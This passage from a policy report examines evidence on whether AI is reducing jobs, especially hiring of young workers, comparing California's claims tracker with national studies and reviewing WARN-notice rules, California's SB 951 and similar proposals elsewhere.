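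Overall, the survey shows almost no gap. In the white-collar sectors, where people have most reason to expect an AI effect, its results are close to ADP's, although its margin of error there runs from about −7 to −35 points. Most of the difference between the two comes from education, health and public administration. Part of it may be due to a change the Census Bureau made in 2024 to the survey's weights, which was meant to improve its estimates of immigration. Counting respondents without weights roughly doubles the survey's overall gap but leaves it less than half the size of ADP's.

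In a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, Tucker used a second government source, administrative records of hiring by age and industry, and found a change in the same direction, with fewer young people entering exposed industries. Those records don't include occupations, so they can't confirm the 19%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary published alongside the revision, that they don't regard any single study as definitive, including their own.

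### Résumés and job postings

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) compares employers instead of occupations, using résumés and job postings covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. From early 2023, junior employment at firms that advertised for generative AI specialists fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The junior decline came mostly from slower hiring, as in the payroll study.

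The firms all faced the same interest rates, but those that recruit AI specialists may have been reorganising for other reasons. The gap also opened early, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have made much use of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the part of the decline they can't otherwise explain began in 2024.

Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain since 2022, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute.

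### Household surveys

The Current Population Survey (CPS), which the Census Bureau conducts every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reaches people whether or not they have a job or have filed for benefits. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, uses it to ask whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. Its main statistic is a dissimilarity index. If p is an occupation's share of workers now and q was its share at the start, then for n occupations:

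index = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|)

Suppose clerks fall from 12% of workers to 10%, nurses rise from 4% to 6% and nothing else changes. The index is 2 points, meaning that 2% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

In its first report, in October 2025, the Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations had changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did after computers and the internet arrived. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) notes that the faster change began before the release. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI was steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from such jobs wasn't rising. The lab reached similar conclusions in June 2026, according to TechInformed. It did so again on 14 October, finding no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment,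 according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the Yale researchers acknowledge that their method would detect widespread disruption but might miss a problem confined to a few groups. The payroll findings are an example of such a narrow problem. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022, and a little over half of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. Even a 21-point difference in growth for those workers comes to less than 1% of all jobs.

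Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic use the same survey to study unemployment directly. They compare workers in the quarter of jobs with the highest AI coverage to the 30% of workers whose jobs have none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The test could detect an increase of about one percentage point, but that would be a large rise for a group with an unemployment rate of around 3%.

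They then looked at how many people aged 22 to 25 start a new job each month. The rate stayed at about 2% for unexposed jobs but fell by about half a percentage point for highly exposed ones, and most of the gap appeared in 2024. On average since ChatGPT's release, the rate for exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022, though this result is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 had no such decline. The researchers point out that the young people who didn't start exposed jobs may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to college.

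Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the CPS to check whether unemployment had risen among recent graduates, as it might if employers were hiring fewer beginners. They looked at June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the job market. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but that broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either. They found some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do from home, which fits Lambert and Schindler's explanation better than the AI one.

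### Danish records

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Humlum and Vestergaard, uses data that most American researchers lack on which workers used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to administrative records of pay and hours. They then compared workers who had taken up chatbots with those who hadn't, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't.

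"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations it studied, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported saving only about 3% of their time, which helps explain why earnings and hours changed so little.

This is strong evidence that chatbots did not quickly cut the pay or hours of people who used them at work. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because a graduate who isn't hired has no hours to cut. The surveys also ended before companies began using AI agents widely, and Danish employers may have responded differently from Californian ones.

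### White-collar jobs below trend

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published an estimate of missing jobs across the whole white-collar workforce. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs by their definition, but would have 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The researchers write that the missing 1.5 million workers are "not being hired in the first place".

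Less than half of that shortfall is an actual decline in employment, and the rest is growth that did not happen. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers could easily produce a fall of roughly 2% in three and a half years by leaving vacancies open, as the first Sacramento insurer did, so the explanation is plausible.

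But the size of the gap depends on the trend line, and comparing against that line can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed after 2019. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. They offer one piece of evidence more closely tied to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it was almost unchanged.

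### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs instead counts the layoffs that employers announce and attribute to AI. The total from May 2023 through October 2026 was 208,000, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of the 1.6 million layoffs US employers made in September.

So few layoffs would be hard to detect in the tracker. If one in eight took place in California and 58% of the workers filed, the layoffs would add about 360 claims a month, less than 1% of the high-exposure total. Employers can overstate or understate AI's role, so the true number could be lower or higher.

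Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's economists expect one more year of low hiring and low firing before AI displacement has a larger effect and layoffs matter more. They reason that automation displaces workers mostly during downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, dropped during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't recover. If the pattern repeats, job losses that don't currently show up in California's claims could turn into layoffs, but they would come during a recession, when claims from every kind of job would also be rising.

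### Which findings conflict

The tracker's flat statewide count is compatible with the 19% gap in the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, because the tracker counts people who lost jobs and filed claims, while the gap mostly reflects people who weren't hired. Yale's results are also consistent with the payroll study, which likewise shows little difference between exposed and unexposed jobs when workers of all ages are included.

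The rise in claims from graduates in exposed jobs in California is harder to reconcile with falling separation rates nationwide. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the tracker's report as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among these graduates, but the tracker shows numbers of claims, not rates. Layoffs can also increase while separations fall, if fewer people quit. And the main ADP sample includes only firms that remained ADP clients throughout, so it omits employers that closed and laid off everyone.

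Estimates of the young workers' gap from ADP's records and the American Community Survey differ by a factor of about seven, even though the two sources measure nearly the same thing over the same years. The two remote-work analyses also can't both be right about the country as a whole.

Fairlie and Wu's result is in tension with the payroll findings but doesn't refute them. Graduates who can't get an office job may work in a shop or a restaurant, which keeps them out of the unemployment figures. Testing that would require following the same graduates from college into their jobs. The résumé and Danish studies both compare users of AI with non-users and reach different conclusions, but the résumé study measures how many junior staff a firm employs, while the Danish study measures workers' pay and hours.

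| Source | Layoffs | Hiring | Employers' stated reasons | How soon | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California tracker | Yes, if workers file | No | No | Monthly, 12 to 24 days after the month ends | Californians who claim benefits |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues and the Stanford–ADP dashboard | Only combined with people who quit | Yes | No | Monthly | Workers at firms that use ADP |
| Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum | Only combined with people who quit | Yes | No | One study, with data to 2025 | US workers with online résumés |
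| Yale Budget Lab | Only through unemployment | No | No | Regular updates, latest in October 2026 | US households |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Only through unemployment | Yes, as new job starts | No | One study, March 2026 | US households, with few young workers in each month's sample |
| Fairlie and Wu | Only through unemployment | No | No | One study, with data to August 2026 | Recent US graduates |
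| Humlum and Vestergaard | Only through lost pay and hours | Not in the main results | No | One study, with surveys to 2024 | Danish workers in 11 occupations |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | No | Indirectly, through job totals and postings | No | One report, November 2026 | US white-collar jobs |
| Goldman Sachs | Yes, if companies blame AI | No | Yes | Count to October 2026 | Companies that announce their reasons |

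## What the state plans to do with the warnings

A surge in high-exposure claims would not automatically trigger a response; officials would have to look at the figures and decide what to do. Neither Newsom's order nor the state's announcements tie any programme or spending to the tracker's figures, and the California Policy Lab hasn't set a threshold for raising an alarm.

### Help that could follow a signal

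The California Employment Development Department (EDD) hopes the tracker will show where workers most need job-search help, retraining and guidance on health coverage. The monthly figures are more useful for planning than for finding individual claimants, who already give EDD their occupations when they apply. For example, the figures could help decide which of the state's 45 local workforce development boards need more money to run job centres and training.

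For some kinds of help, the cause of a layoff hardly matters. A programmer who loses her job needs health insurance and job leads whether her employer replaced her with AI or ran out of money. The cause matters more for retraining. If she lost her job in a temporary slump, she may do best to wait for similar work. But if AI has permanently reduced the demand for programmers, a new occupation may make more sense, provided AI isn't about to affect that one too. The tracker can't distinguish these cases, so it is more useful for deciding where to send general help than for deciding whom to retrain.

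Work Share is meant to prevent layoffs. An employer cuts the hours of a group of workers instead of dismissing some of them, and EDD pays each worker a share of the weekly unemployment benefit equal to the percentage cut. The technical writer in Long Beach, for example, earns $2,000 a week. If her employer cut her hours by 20%, she would lose $400 in pay and receive $90, which is 20% of the $450 maximum benefit. Her weekly income would be $1,690, compared with $450 if she were laid off.

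Work Share works well when business is likely to recover. If AI has permanently taken over a fifth of the work, the program only postpones the decision about layoffs, though it gives people time to look for other jobs while they are still employed. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom lists higher enrolment in employment insurance, "including employment stability payments", among the order's aims, and the quoted phrase probably refers to Work Share.

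The state has already begun preparing in two ways that do not depend on what the tracker shows. It made a grant of nearly $750,000 for an AI workforce strategy. Divided among the 45 boards, that would be less than $17,000 each, which might pay for planning but not for much retraining. The state has also started AI-Ready California, a pilot that offers short credentials in using AI.

### The order's other deadlines

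The dashboard came out early, but it is less clear what happened to the order's other requirements.

| Requirement | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 19 August 2026 | Launched 25 June |
| Review of research and early warning signs | 19 August 2026 | No public version known |
| Review of how collective bargaining deals with new technology | 15 October 2026 | Unclear |
| AI playbook for displaced workers | 15 October 2026 | No public version known |
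| Recommendations on the WARN Act | 17 November 2026 | Unclear |
| Recommendations on severance and other support | Mid-November 2026 | Unclear |
| Summaries of what businesses say about technology and hiring | Twice a year through 2027 | Unclear |

The agencies may have met deadlines without publishing anything, since they could have given the documents straight to the governor.

The August review matters most for the tracker. According to the law firm Duane Morris, three state bodies had to review research on AI's effects on California's workers, including any group it affects disproportionately, and on "early economic warning signals of future labor disruptions". The review would be a natural place to specify how large a rise in claims should worry the state and which other figures officials should check before acting.

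EDD's playbook is supposed to modernise job training, connect displaced workers with it and update the list of industries that training programmes target. EDD must also collect feedback from businesses on how technology affects hiring and workforce decisions, according to another firm's summary of the order (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The feedback could reveal hiring freezes, which produce no claims, but only if businesses choose to mention them.

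The agencies must also consider broader ideas, such as employee-owned companies and universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of invested wealth. Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* notes that the order doesn't have the force of law. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the later business summaries will depend on whether the next governor wants them.

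### How a WARN notice works

A WARN notice could supply the employer's reason for a layoff, which unemployment claims lack. California's version of the law covers workplaces that have had at least 75 employees at some point in the past year. The employer must give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days, shutting down, or moving at least 100 miles away. The notice goes to the affected workers, EDD, the local workforce board and the heads of the city and county governments. These rules appear in the legal text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The federal law has a higher threshold of 100 full-time employees, according to the California Workplace Law Blog (2025).

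Notices also arrive much sooner than the tracker's figures. Suppose an employer notified EDD on 3 July 2026 of a layoff on 1 September. The first tracker figures to include the resulting claims were due on 15 October, 15 weeks after the notice, and the three-month average would have shown only a third of the increase.

A notice can also lead to help for workers before they lose their jobs. Since January 2026, employers have had to state whether they will arrange services for the workers, such as an orientation on finding new jobs. Employers that choose to arrange services must do so within 30 days of the notice, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026).

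The drawback is that the warnings miss some job losses. A company that lays off 40 people in January and another 40 in March doesn't meet California's definition of a mass layoff, and neither does one with 60 employees that dismisses them a few at a time. Workers with less than six months' service in the past year don't count towards the 50-person threshold. A company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave has no layoff to report.

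### New York's empty checkbox

In March 2025, New York's labor department added a checkbox to its WARN form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. The 160-odd companies that left the box blank in the first year gave reasons such as economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or relocation, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

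AI may have played no part in any of those layoffs, but that seems unlikely. If it had contributed at just 2% of the companies, about three of them should have ticked the box. With 160 companies and a 2% chance each, the probability that none would tick it is about 4%:

0.98¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.04

Employers nationwide cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Giella reports. That share is hard to reconcile with zero, even though the announcements cover different employers and mostly a later period, and companies can exaggerate AI's role in them.

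The form may explain part of the difference. The lawyers Gutstein and Uddin (2025) describe the checkbox as mandatory. But New York didn't amend the underlying law, and according to the National Law Review, employers may be unsure whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure whether ordinary AI software counts as "automation", and whether AI must be the only reason or one of several.

Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut law has required employers whose layoffs require a federal WARN notice to tell the state labor department whether the cuts are related to AI or other technological change, according to the National Law Review. The rule is two months old, so it is too early to compare its results with New York's.

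### What became of SB 951

California's own reporting law is Senate Bill 951, by state senator Eloise Gómez Reyes. The final version passed the Assembly by 56 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 10 on 31 August 2026. Newsom signed it on 30 September, seven weeks before his agencies' recommendations on the WARN Act were due.

The law applies when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. The employer's notice must then include:

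- how many jobs it is cutting because of the technology, in which occupations and where
- which of the workers' job functions it will automate
- what type of AI or other technology it is using
- the statement "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top

EDD must publish summaries of the notices and a statewide total every quarter. Giella and others give July 2027 as the start date, but the law sets no date. GovBuddy notes that most California laws without one take effect on the 1 January after they are signed, so employers may have to comply six months earlier than they expect.

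The bill went further in May, when it covered layoffs of 25 or more people and would have required employers to tell EDD when they stopped hiring for an occupation entirely because of AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). By 22 June, it covered only layoffs of 50 or more people that were caused entirely by AI, according to a legal analysis published by Reuters (2026). Legislators later added layoffs that AI caused in substantial part, but they dropped the hiring notice. Employers that failed to give that notice would have faced a penalty of up to $500 a day, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026).

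The hiring notice was arguably the most useful part, because payroll studies suggest that AI is reducing the hiring of young people more than it is causing layoffs. But it would have missed many cases because it applied only when a company permanently stopped hiring for a position. A company that cut its graduate hires from 50 to 10 would not have had to report it.

EDD must send the legislature a report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028. The law lists four topics, including recommendations for a public hiring notice and hiring trends by AI exposure, but the report only has to cover "one or more" of them. EDD could meet the requirement with a summary of existing research.

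### Should employers have to give a reason?

The main argument for compulsory reporting is that only the company knows why it cut the jobs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) argues that policymakers lack reliable data on when, where and how AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. Notices under the new law would also name the occupations involved, and could help the California Policy Lab find the comparison layoffs missing from its six-employer test.

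The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The final law limits both by applying only to employers that already have to file a notice and, according to Littler, leaving the penalties unchanged. EDD estimated that an April version would cost the state $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year after that, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). The final version requires less, so it may be cheaper.

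The more serious objection is that employers may not give useful answers, because SB 951 doesn't define "in substantial part". A company that replaces call-centre staff with a chatbot clearly has to report it, but one that cuts jobs in anticipation of AI could argue either way. Readers of the quarterly total wouldn't know which kinds of job cuts employers had counted.

Connecticut requires every employer that files a notice to say whether technology was involved, but California requires the extra details only from employers that decide it was. If a California notice doesn't mention AI, the employer may have considered the question and answered no, or may never have considered it. Requiring every employer that files to answer yes or no would be an easy improvement.

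Employers could be less honest about whether AI caused layoffs if their answer had consequences. The National Law Review describes a proposed New York law that would give workers displaced by technology 90 days of continued employment or equivalent pay, or a place in a retraining programme. That would help the workers but give employers a strong reason to blame something else. SB 951 calls only for information, so California employers have less to lose by admitting that AI replaced people, though they may still prefer to avoid the publicity.

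The reports seem worth collecting, since the state already receives the notices and needs only a little more information. But a low count would not be good evidence that AI is causing few layoffs, because a reporting system can easily miss them, as New York's count of zero shows.

Politics may also have helped the bill. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it, and Newsom signed three other laws on AI at work the same day. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had told Newsom his decisions on their nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that they won seven of the nine.

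### Advice on using the tracker

Ben Hyman, who led the research, told Route Fifty that the findings are "an early signal, not a call for any particular policy response". He and his colleagues treat the tracker as one signal among several. In the same article, RAND's Jeffrey Wenger urged caution and said that AI may also create many jobs. Unemployment claims don't count new jobs. Wenger thinks policymakers should look at both how many workers are displaced and how well they can adapt.

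The state would have to follow claimants after they file to learn whether they find similar work. Suppose 1,000 programmers lose their jobs. The state would need a very different response if 900 found similar work within three months than if only 300 did, but the tracker would show the same number of initial claims in both cases. The California Policy Lab's wider research on whether displaced workers find comparable pay could eventually help.

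The Bureau of Labor Statistics recently published its own AI-exposure categories for occupations alongside its ten-year employment projections. In *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, EDD director Nancy Farias said the department was working to combine measures like these with California's employment data. If the federal categories don't rely on OpenAI's or Anthropic's work, sorting the same unemployment claims by them would be a useful check on the tracker's two scores.

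The lack of a formal trigger is sensible for now. Extended unemployment benefits start automatically when a state's unemployment rate passes set levels, but a similar rule for the tracker would be risky while its seasonally adjusted averages are so new. Without any agreed level, though, officials can put off a decision indefinitely. As a compromise, the state could commit in advance to an investigation, such as contacting the employers behind a rise, once claims have stayed above a published level for several months.

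### Other states and Congress

Hyman told Route Fifty that he hoped the dashboard would be useful to policymakers in other states, but it isn't clear whether any have adopted the method. They could do so fairly cheaply because the exposure scores are public and every state keeps unemployment insurance records. Each state would still have to match its own occupation codes to the scores.

New York may soon require companies with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. Its legislature passed a bill with this requirement in June 2026, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Unlike a WARN notice, an annual report doesn't depend on a mass layoff, so it could cover jobs that companies stopped filling. In late August, the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according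 to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

In Congress, Democratic senator Mark Warner and Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under the bill, businesses and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI, and the department would publish the combined figures. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. One of them, Sara Jacobs of California, said the bill would also produce data on hiring and retraining, according to Giella. Neither version has become law. A national rule would let researchers compare California with other states using one definition of an AI layoff, which the current mix of state laws doesn't allow.
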